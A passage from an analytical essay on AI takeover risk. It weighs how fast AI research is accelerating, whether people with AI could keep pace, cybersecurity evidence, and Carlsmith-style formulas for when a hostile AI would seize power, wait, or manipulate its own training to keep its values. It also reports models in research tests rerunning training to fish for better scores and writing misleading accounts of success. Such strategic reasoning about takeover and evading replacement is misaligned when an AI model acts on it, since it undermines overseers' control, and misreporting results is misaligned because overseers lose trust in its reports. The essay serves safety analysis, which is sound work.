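Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of Epoch AI made similar comparisons for other kinds of software in *Estimating idea production* (2024). They got about 0.8 for the chess engine Stockfish and about 1.4 for image-recognition programs.

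Davidson and Houlden of Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, used a central estimate of 1.2 and a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started from historical figures like these and adjusted them by judgement, partly because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper to run. They estimated that once AI could do all the research, there was about a 60% chance of more than three years of normal progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time.

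These numbers come from periods when human research teams grew steadily. If many AI researchers were added suddenly, each might achieve less at first because of the penalty for parallel work. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether *r* is above or below 1, so the history of software doesn't show whether the loop would speed up or slow down.

### Chips, ceilings and slow experiments

The simple model treats research as pure thinking, but AI researchers also have to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate suggesting that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments.

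Suppose that thinking and experiments matter equally, so that research speed grows with the square root of each. If the number of chips stays fixed, doubling AI's capability makes research only 1.41 times as fast. Even with *r* at 1.2, each doubling then takes 26% longer than the last, because 2^(1/1.2) / √2 is 1.26. The loop would speed up only if *r* were above 2.

Better researchers might need fewer experiments, which would ease this limit. Cunningham and colleagues say that one attempt to measure how far researchers can replace experiments with thinking was inconclusive. The number of chips would also keep growing, because more capable AI brings in revenue that pays for more of them. This second feedback loop is slower because companies have to build factories and data centres, which people can block. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects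 in the first three months of 2026.

Another objection is that ideas get harder to find. The value of *r* already includes this effect, but only on the assumption that ideas get harder to find at a steady rate, and some kinds of improvement soon reach a limit. A program that runs at 50% of a chip's maximum efficiency can only get twice as fast. Further progress in one part of a process can also stop making much difference to the whole. If training has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls only to 50.5% of the original. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI research to have "growth spurts", which end when the remaining work is in areas where AI helps less.

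Data could be a bottleneck too. Some researchers think most of the apparent progress in algorithms is due to better training data. AI can produce some of that data, for example by designing practice tasks that a computer can mark, but data on how business decisions or medical treatments turn out has to come from the real world.

The need for real-world testing also limits the range of fields in which a lead can grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, but expects slower progress in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. An AI could therefore far surpass people in programming and mathematics while its lead in medicine or management stayed modest.

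### Can AI do the research alone?

The model assumes that AI does all the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that most tests of whether AI can do this cover software engineering rather than choosing which ideas to pursue. Two studies from 2026 tried to cover the whole research process.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI could match a recent discovery by human researchers, a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper describing the discovery, to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

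On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But Sol's method made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 15%. Even this gain seemed to come from older methods that Sol already knew. Fable 5 achieved about 2%, effectively no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both models' write-ups gave a misleading impression of success.

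Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training did not match its result either, and neither did Fable 5 when Owen and Bye gave it the text. So the models had trouble both coming up with the idea and making it work once they knew it.

The comparison is harsh because the human method was a published success, and most research ideas fail. A typical researcher with the same task and budget might also have found nothing. The test covered only one discovery. Still, a system that could run the feedback loop alone would need to make such discoveries regularly, and to report honestly when it had not.

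In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested less clearly defined work. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both. According to the team's summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents had dropped their ambitious targets on the first day and ignored some instructions. Two papers are a tiny sample, and authors may favour answers that resemble their own.

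As in the earlier tests of research judgement, AI does better when a person has already set the direction. Anthropic compared its models' decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that its 2025 models did better half the time, while Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, a lead of about 100 points by the Elo formula. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model from only a fairly vague prompt.

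### How much faster research is going

AI can speed up AI research long before it can do the research alone, and figures from AI companies suggest that it already does. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing that went to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures show that the companies use AI heavily, but they don't measure how much faster the companies' models are improving.

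A common measure of AI capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from dozens of tests. It places models and tests on one scale, so that a model's expected score on a test depends on how far the model is above or below the test's difficulty. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. In November, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record.

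METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, used Anthropic's version of this index to study the company's progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and saw results for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in that earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

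The estimate depends on the method. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also relied on evidence that the public can't check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers.

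There are still good reasons to take the finding seriously. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and its result is higher than Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. One indicator in the private version of that report already implied a factor of 1.97, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The result is also higher than some well-informed people expected. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.)

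### From faster research to a runaway loop

Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the researchers' speed, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Part of the progress comes from using more computing for training, which AI researchers don't speed up directly. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, training computing grows about 4.5-fold a year, while better software adds the equivalent of another ninefold. On a logarithmic scale, software contributes 59% of the total. To double the total without faster growth in computing, software must improve 2.7 times as fast:

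(2 − 0.41) / 0.59 = 2.7

Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the speed-up in software. If experiments and researchers' labour matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra estimates that labour has to speed up about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

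The agreement between those figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. Cotra's calculation also starts from METR's uncertain estimate. If overall progress had become only 1.4 times as fast, software would be improving about 1.7 times as fast, and the same method would imply a labour speed-up of about three times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

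AI can make a researcher ten times as fast even though it fails at whole research projects. If AI does 90% of a researcher's work almost instantly, the researcher finishes projects ten times as fast. But the speed-up then stays at tenfold until AI takes over some of the remaining 10%. According to the *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The agents in the two tests lacked similar skills, so the last 10% may take longer to automate than the first 90%.

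Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out how strong the loop would have to be to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. Each doubling in training efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. If *r* is 1, those points have to roughly double the research effort to keep up with harder ideas, so each point has to add about 15%. In April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up from AI.Their models had gained about 16 points since the time when AI gave them little or no measurable help, so the speed-up works out at 9% per point, less than the 15% needed.

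On some assumptions, newer figures bring the calculation closer to that level. If the speed-up rose from four times to twelve between April and November, and capability rose at the usual 14 points a year, each point added about 14% to the speed-up. If capability rose twice as fast, as METR's finding suggests, each point added about 7%. Both percentages are probably too high, since people exaggerate the speed-up and it applies only to their own labour, which is one part of research. So the loop may be speeding up AI research without being strong enough to keep accelerating by itself.

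That could change as AI takes over more of the work. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that the speed-up keeps growing despite the parts of research that AI still does badly, so it is better evidence that a short timetable is possible than that it is likely.

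### How long would the modest lead last?

The ECI shows how fast AI is improving, but not how long AI would take to go from slightly better than people to far better. It has no fixed mark for the best human experts, and a point on the index has no fixed value in Elo points, because scores on some tests rise much more sharply with capability than scores on others. The index also averages over many skills, and AI may pass people in some of them years before others.

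How long the modest stage lasts therefore depends on how many ECI points it spans, which nobody knows. At 14 points a year, it would last six months in a skill where it spans 7 points and three years in one where it spans 42. At twice that pace, it would last half as long. The earlier comparison of chess with ARC-AGI-3 suggests that the span differs greatly between skills.

We can estimate how much faster the index would rise with the example system. Suppose 10,000 copies of it join a company with 2,000 human researchers, and each group's output grows with the square root of its size. By the earlier figures, the copies do about 94 times as much research as the humans. If experiments matter as much as labour and the number of chips stays the same, software improves about ten times as fast at first. Training efficiency that triples every year doubles in about seven and a half months, so the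 first doubling would take a little over three weeks.

If *r* is 1.2, each later doubling takes 26% longer, as in the calculation with experiments. The first three doublings would take only about three months and add about 14 ECI points, or a year's usual progress. Ten doublings would take a little over two years, compared with about three at the usual pace. So even a loop that keeps slowing down could quickly turn a modest lead into a large one if "modest" covers a narrow range of capability, but it would save much less time if the range is wide.

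This example uses only 1% of the copies so that the company has chips left for experiments. It also assumes the copies can do every part of the research. If people still had to make some decisions, the first doubling would take longer.

Forecasters disagree about when AI will reach that level. In August 2025, METR asked experts and forecasters with strong records how likely it was that effective computing (training computing multiplied by software efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20% and the forecasters' was 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028.

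In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

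Patel's forecast relies on progress in mathematics carrying over to AI research and then to everything else. But AI research, unlike mathematics, needs a lot of computing for experiments, and much other work has slow or unclear results. Erdil argues that limits on computing would slow an intelligence explosion. The tests of whole research projects support Erdil's caution, while METR's finding supports Patel's view that the acceleration has already begun.

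Neither forecast covers how long AI would stay only modestly ahead of humans. That stage might be shorter if the first system able to do all AI research arrived in 2040 rather than 2028. Companies would probably own far more chips by 2040, so the system could start with many more copies and more computing power for experiments.

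## Comparing the AI with people who also use AI

The example system is 200 points above the best human expert working without AI, but few experts would still work without AI by the time a company could build such a system. If an expert submits the unedited work of an AI that is 150 points above the best human, the example system's lead shrinks to 50 points and its expected score falls from 76% to 57%. An expert who can improve on the AI's work would narrow the gap further.

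Several critics of the case for danger expect AI to improve a great deal but argue that people will become more capable along with it.

### Two firms and a moving target

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other consisting entirely of AI. Both can use the same AI for short-term work such as programming and design, so the all-AI firm's only advantage is its AI chief executive. Barak and Edelman expect that advantage to be small, because extra intelligence helps less with plans that span years. A hostile AI would be in the same position as the all-AI firm. To take control, it would have to be more powerful than a future humanity with its own AI.

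Barak and Edelman also distinguish two ways of using AI for strategy. An AI adviser recommends a decision, such as selling at a loss, and explains how it would improve something people can measure, such as market share. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy that has no short explanation, just as a chess engine may sacrifice its queen for reasons that only become clear from an enormous tree of possible moves. The owners would have to trust it for years before they saw any benefit, and Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would. They are more hopeful about advisers, partly because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. For example, undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, even though it took several scientific revolutions to discover.

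One of their footnotes shows how this could go wrong. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess engine consistently beat engines playing alone. Nobody seems to have held a major tournament of this kind since the much stronger AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the person would no longer add anything. A chess player can then defer to the engine without losing anything, but a chief executive who defers to an AI is safe only if the AI's goal is for the firm to succeed.

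Grace makes a similar argument about tools, calling human-level capability "a moving target". An AI agent that made art by itself would be much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with an image generator. Grace thinks agents might still keep three advantages over people with tools. First, it may be impossible to build some abilities into a tool without also creating an agent. Second, an agent can use the final goal to guide every small choice. Third, built-in abilities are quicker to use than tools, though this matters less for large decisions. People who are good at mental arithmetic may save money on groceries, but anyone can fetch a calculator for a large financial decision.

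An agent's advantage would therefore be greatest in rapid exchanges and smallest in large, slow projects such as scientific research. Grace doesn't conclude that people would keep up forever. But with a smaller gap, power would shift to AI more slowly, leaving time for measures such as subsidising human involvement.

### Intelligence, power and slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the argument from tools to society as a whole. They say the important question about AI is how much power it has, meaning its ability to modify its environment. Like Grace, they attribute human power to shared knowledge and tools more than to better brains. They consider AI one more tool and see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI".

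Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for tasks that depend on speed, such as chess. When a real task needs superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and leave people in control of the whole. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction has held so far, but barely, because the best bots now match professionals. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that better AI can improve the performance of people who use it as well as that of AI working alone. A proper test would therefore compare the bots with professionals who use the best AI themselves.

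Their other main argument is that organisations adopt new technology slowly. They studied about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour for serious decisions, such as whether a child is at risk, and found that most used decades-old statistical methods. Caution is often justified. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer during testing. Electricity took nearly 40 years to make factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign them around production lines. Although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, they used it for at most 3.5% of working hours.

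If organisations give AI important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, AI will gain power gradually and people will have time to correct mistakes. This argument is good for accidents but weaker for an AI that behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor see this deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix, partly with the help of AI.

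Slow adoption can also be dangerous, because it delays defences. An attacker doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan clarify that their argument from slow adoption is about jobs and the economy. For deliberate harm, they say the outcome depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can withstand and recover from attacks.

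Their view of the feedback loop in AI research has also changed. In the 2025 guide, they said their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the technology. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said that it holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, though he was not very worried about that. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast society is transformed, but they now treat a runaway loop as something to test for. METR's finding at Anthropic suggests that research has already sped up.

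### Can people trust the AI that helps them?

All these arguments assume that the AI helping people is loyal to them. Grace points out that people can't yet verify what an AI values, so even a loyal system is worth less to them than one whose loyalty they could verify. This makes it harder for a hostile AI to win a position of power, because people may prefer a slightly worse worker whom they trust. It also limits how much help people can safely accept from AI.

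Karnofsky argues in the Cold Takes essay that a balance of power between AI owners does not protect people if the AIs share aims that conflict with ours and are willing to work together. Many people expect competition between owners to provide protection because, if every large company and government has its own AI, the others can stop any one that attacks. But if the AIs work together, the danger depends on the combined strength of all the AIs, whoever nominally owns them, compared with that of people.

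Relying on several AIs protects people much more if the AIs go wrong independently. Suppose people use five AIs from different developers, and each has a 10% chance of being hostile. All five will be hostile in only one case in 100,000 if the chances are independent, but in 10% of cases if the sole cause is a flaw in a training method they share. The real figure is probably somewhere between, because developers train their AIs with similar methods and text.

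One loyal AI among five may not be enough either. People would have to know which one was loyal, and they might ignore its warning if the other four said nothing was wrong.

But people can use some kinds of AI help without trusting the AI. If an AI writes a mathematical proof that a program is secure, a simple checker can confirm the proof whatever the AI's aims are. Barak and Edelman hope that AI will make such proofs common enough to keep attackers out of sensitive systems. They also suggest using AIs trained only for short tasks to monitor more ambitious ones. No simple checker can confirm advice on diplomacy or a judgement that another AI is safe. So a balance of power is most useful where people can check an AI's work instead of having to trust it.

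### When human decisions are the slow part

Checking also takes time. Suppose a project has 100 steps, and each would take a person eight hours of thought. At ten times human speed, an AI needs 48 minutes per step and finishes in 80 hours. If a person spends half an hour approving each step before the next one starts, the project takes 130 hours, assuming reviewers work in shifts around the clock. With one reviewer who works eight hours a day, it takes more than three weeks. Reviewing only every tenth step cuts the total to 85 hours, but the AI then takes ten steps between checks.

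Narayanan and Kapoor accept this criticism of human approval. They expect that if a person must approve every action, either that person will start approving actions without checking them or their firm will lose to a less careful rival. They prefer controls that don't slow ordinary work, such as giving each AI access only to what its task requires, monitoring for unusual behaviour, and automatic cut-offs like those stock exchanges introduced after a sudden crash in 2010.

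Cotra thinks competition could still leave humans with only nominal control. In a conversation with Narayanan, Cotra describes a world in which people are chief executives only "on paper", because any firm that overruled its AI would fall behind. Narayanan agrees that this world is coming, but expects it to take decades and isn't sure it would be dangerous. No firm can compete without the internet today, Narayanan says, and nobody regards that as a loss of control. This comparison doesn't address Cotra's main worry, that AI might have aims of its own.

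How fast careful firms would disappear depends on how much they lose by being careful. Suppose firms run entirely by AI start with 10% of a market, and the others grow by 10% a year. The AI-run firms would reach half the market in 25 years if they grew by 20% a year, and in less than four if they doubled in size every year. A modest lead in strategy might give them only the slower growth rate, though a large advantage in speed could give them the faster one.

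Careful firms don't always lose. In self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety was part of the reason, but they contrast this with social media, where competition led companies to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms. Harm from a recommendation algorithm is harder to trace to the company responsible than a car crash is. Slowly handing a company's strategy to an AI looks more like the social media case, since no single decision would clearly be the cause of the harm.

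### Computer security as a test

Computer security is the best available evidence of what happens when both sides get better AI. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic did not release it to the public. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how the company gave a few major technology companies access through Project Glasswing, so they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

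Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security tests, most of which measure the ability to exploit known flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), reaching in April a level the trend predicted for about November. Britain's AI Security Institute also found it to be a step up, especially in simulated attacks with many stages (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

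It is less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so more searching might explain much of the rise. In curl, a widely used program that people and AI tools had already examined closely, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

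The curl result is encouraging for defenders. If a program contains a limited number of flaws and its owners repair each one they find, a slightly better AI will find little that its predecessors missed. Defenders also have better access to their own software than attackers do. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan add that automatic tools have for years been far better than people at finding some kinds of flaw. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a standard part of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful and for a time teenagers could bring down some of the largest websites.

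The first months after the announcement were calmer than many people had feared. By May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that security specialists were reacting fairly calmly. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) concluded from early users' accounts that results might depend on how well people directed the models and checked their findings. This supports the critics' view that the contest is really between people who use AI on both sides.

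But the defenders' head start was short, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were catching up. In late June, eleven weeks after the announcement, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that governments no longer believed they could keep such abilities from malicious users.

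A head start helps only those who can use it in time:

time exposed = time needed to repair − head start

With a head start of eleven weeks, a software company that repairs its products in four weeks is never exposed. A hospital that needs a year to update its systems is exposed for 41 weeks. Doubling the head start would reduce that to 30 weeks, but halving the hospital's update time would reduce it to 15. These figures assume that attackers have no comparable tool during the head start. They still show why Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient, and why they want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids as well as technology companies.

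Faster repairs also carry risks, because rushed repairs can fail when they change core parts of a system. In November, Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) describes a month of failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and American government agencies. Some appeared to come from security repairs or routine updates. The government said it had no sign that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, although a separate attack breached an unclassified system at the CIA.

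So defence has roughly kept pace with a modest improvement in attack, at least among large organisations, but the effort has strained the systems they were protecting. The evidence covers only eight months, can't include attacks that nobody has noticed, and comes from contests in which people directed the AI. In 2016, the American defence research agency DARPA finished a competition between fully automatic attackers and defenders, in which defences had to respond within seconds. In the conversation with Cotra, Narayanan regrets that nobody has repeated it, because regular contests would show whether better AI was helping attackers more than defenders.

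### Why biology is different

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but protecting people from a new disease takes much longer because developers have to test a vaccine, manufacture it and distribute it. If designing the vaccine takes ten days and those steps take 290, an AI that designs it ten times faster only shortens the total from 300 days to 291.

Attackers face slow physical steps too. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that written instructions don't supply. Defenders can make those steps harder by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. These measures would work whether or not the attacker had used AI, but they have to be in place beforehand.

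Narayanan told Cotra that, even without AI, society was in a fairly good position on computer security and a terrible one on pandemics. Cotra asked what should happen if a trial showed that AI could already guide untrained students through making a deadly virus. Narayanan would prefer to control materials, but could accept some form of pause in AI development if the evidence was compelling and the pause would keep the ability from attackers. So even someone who expects defence to keep up in most fields can imagine a modest improvement in AI arriving before biological defences are ready.

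### The example system against people with AI

Suppose first that people have a million copies of an equally capable AI that runs just as fast and shares their aims. The example system would lose its lead in quality, speed and numbers, and people's greater resources would matter a great deal. In the earlier chess estimate, an extra pawn is worth about 300 points, so the side with the pawn would score 85% against an equally skilled opponent. The example system's best chance would be in fast exchanges, where its opponents lose time whenever they wait for human approval. People could reduce that weakness by deciding in advance what their automatic defences may do.

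None of this applies if the AI that people use is the example system itself. That system is assumed to have aims that conflict with theirs, so more copies of it would only make their position worse.

If people's AI is loyal but a year older than the AI they face, how far behind it is depends on the field. Chess programs gained about 37 rating points a year, which gives the newer program an expected score of only 55% against the older one. AI's cybersecurity skills have improved much faster. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that these skills were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. At those rates, the newer system's skills would be about three to six times those of the older one.

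Older AI is also cheaper. If the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, people can run 13 copies of the older system for what one cost a year earlier. The extra copies would help people find software flaws that the older AI can recognise, but not flaws beyond its ability.

A feedback loop in AI research would make the same delay more serious. In the earlier example, where 10,000 copies of the system joined an AI company, training efficiency would double about seven times in the first year. That corresponds to roughly 32 points on Epoch's capability index, or more than two years of progress at the usual pace. People using a year-old AI would then face an opponent with more than a modest lead.

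## Judging when an AI with a modest lead would gain by acting

A bank clerk with keys to the vault could steal a fortune, but most clerks would lose by trying, because the police would probably catch them and they already have decent jobs. The example system is in a similar position. We assume its aims conflict with ours, so it has no loyalty to hold it back, but it might still do better by cooperating with people, either permanently or until its chances improve.

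### Two levels of advantage

Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" means a level of technology and other advantages sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, argues that an AI could warrant concern before it reached that level, although writers often assume that a hostile AI would behave well until then. For example, an AI that killed most of humanity and destroyed itself in the process would be catastrophic without ever controlling the world.

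Sotala therefore adds the term "major strategic advantage" for enough superiority to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A catastrophe here means serious damage to human well-being worldwide, with at least ten million deaths.

This lower bar doesn't correspond to any fixed level of intelligence. Someone with authority over a large nuclear arsenal could start a world war without being cleverer than other people. How good an AI would have to be at biological warfare depends on the strength of the world's defences. An AI might need only one such skill, so a system that was worse than people at most things could still clear the bar. As a reader of Sotala's post pointed out, making society less vulnerable in general raises the bar for many kinds of AI.

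An AI would be more likely to kill ten million people while trying to get something else, since most aims would give it no reason to want the deaths themselves. The killing might happen in an attempt that failed, so we need to know when an AI would make an attempt that might fail.

### The decision as a formula

The philosopher Carlsmith, in the second essay of a 2025 series on solving the alignment problem, treats this as a choice between an AI's best way of seizing power and its best way of continuing to cooperate. If *p* is the chance of success, acting pays when:

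*p* × (value of success) + (1 − *p*) × (value of failure) > value of cooperating

Suppose success is worth 1 to the AI, failure 0 and cooperating 0.3. Acting is then better for the AI than cooperating only if *p*, the chance of success, is above 0.3. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Acting pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| Success 1, failure 0, cooperating 0.3 | 30% |
| Cooperating is worth 0.8 | 80% |
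| Failure is worth −1 | 65% |
| The AI dislikes the methods it would have to use, at a cost of 0.2 | 50% |
| Cooperating is worth 0.02 | 2% |

Carlsmith points out that a decisive advantage makes most of these considerations irrelevant. If an AI is almost certain to win, it can ignore how bad failure would be. If it can win in many ways, it can avoid the methods it dislikes. Even a very slight preference for success over cooperation is then enough reason to act.

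People could dissuade an AI with a modest lead from acting by making its attempts less likely to succeed, making failure worse for it or making cooperation more attractive. Aims that would be disastrous in a far more capable AI might therefore do little harm in a slightly superhuman one.

### Acting now or later

An AI that expects its chances to improve can also cooperate for now and act later. Suppose that its chance of success is 0.3 today and would be 0.9 in a year. Let *q* be the chance that its developer replaces it during that year, and assume that replacement is as bad for it as failure. Waiting is then worth:

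0.9 × (1 − *q*)

This is better than acting today as long as *q* is below two thirds, so an AI with a 60% chance of losing its opportunity would still behave well for the whole year.

The AI could also act at some point between today and next year. Suppose that its chance of success starts at 30% and rises by five percentage points a month, while its risk of being replaced is 10% a month. Over a year that risk adds up to 72%, so waiting the full year is worse than acting today. If it waits three months, its chance of avoiding replacement and then succeeding is 0.45 × 0.9³, or about 33%. That is better than either alternative, so the AI would act while it was still more likely to fail than to succeed.

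The result depends heavily on the assumption that replacement is as bad as failure. If the AI's successor would have the same aims, the AI loses little by being replaced and should almost always wait. If replacement is as bad as failure and also likely, continuing to cooperate is worth less than 0.3, which makes acting today more attractive.

The example also assumes that the AI's chances of success rise over time and that it can estimate them. People's defences might improve faster than the AI does, which would be a reason to act early. A system with a modest lead may also be little better than people at predicting the outcome of something nobody has tried before. If it overestimated its chances, it would act too soon and give people a warning, possibly while doing great harm.

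Rival AIs make waiting riskier. If two systems could each win after long enough preparation, each risks the other moving first. Sotala describes a scenario in which many developers build AIs that are not yet very capable, and each AI reasons that a stronger one elsewhere will soon end its chance of winning. Several of them attack despite poor odds and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

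An AI might also seek far less than control of the world, such as enough independence to protect itself from stronger AIs. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that could manipulate its own training to keep people from changing its values, but couldn't escape or take over. Manipulating its training might be its best option. The feedback loop in AI research would make AI more powerful mainly by producing new models, so the system may do best by passing its aims on to its successor. If it valued such a successor at 0.6 and had a 70% chance of getting one, the attempt would be worth 0.42 even if failure were worth nothing. That is more than it would get by cooperating, and people might not notice the attempt.

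### Would power be worth the trouble?

Grace doubts that many goals would make seizing power worthwhile. Grace wants some good romance, for example, and being handed control of the universe would probably help a little. But taking over the universe would be extremely difficult and take vast resources, so it is a ridiculous way to find a partner. The same is true of almost any human goal. An AI may find taking over easier than a person would, but Grace asks whether it would be so much easier that it becomes the AI's best option.

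For most ordinary goals, cooperation is worth nearly as much as a successful takeover. An AI trying to increase Amazon's market share might achieve 95% of its goal by selling things, so it would need more than a 95% chance of success to gain by attempting a takeover, and a system with a modest lead is unlikely to have that.

Grace adds that gathering power first is worthwhile only for long-term goals. A player who wants to win a timed chess game already under way shouldn't spend the time raising money for lessons. People rarely plan a century ahead, so companies may have little reason to train AI that does. Carlsmith partly agrees, but notes that some useful jobs, such as helping a company grow over five years, require planning far enough ahead for power to be useful.

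Grace's objection is most convincing for AIs with a modest lead, because a takeover would be hardest for them. It is less convincing for small acts, such as secretly using extra computers or avoiding a shutdown, which take little effort and would help with many goals. Developers will also train many different systems, and only one needs a goal that makes a larger attempt worthwhile.

### Peace as the better bargain

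People could also make cooperation more valuable. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose doing this by law. They focus mainly on AIs of "moderate power", which are roughly as capable as humans and have some chance of escaping human control but would risk a great deal in a conflict. This category includes AIs with a modest lead.

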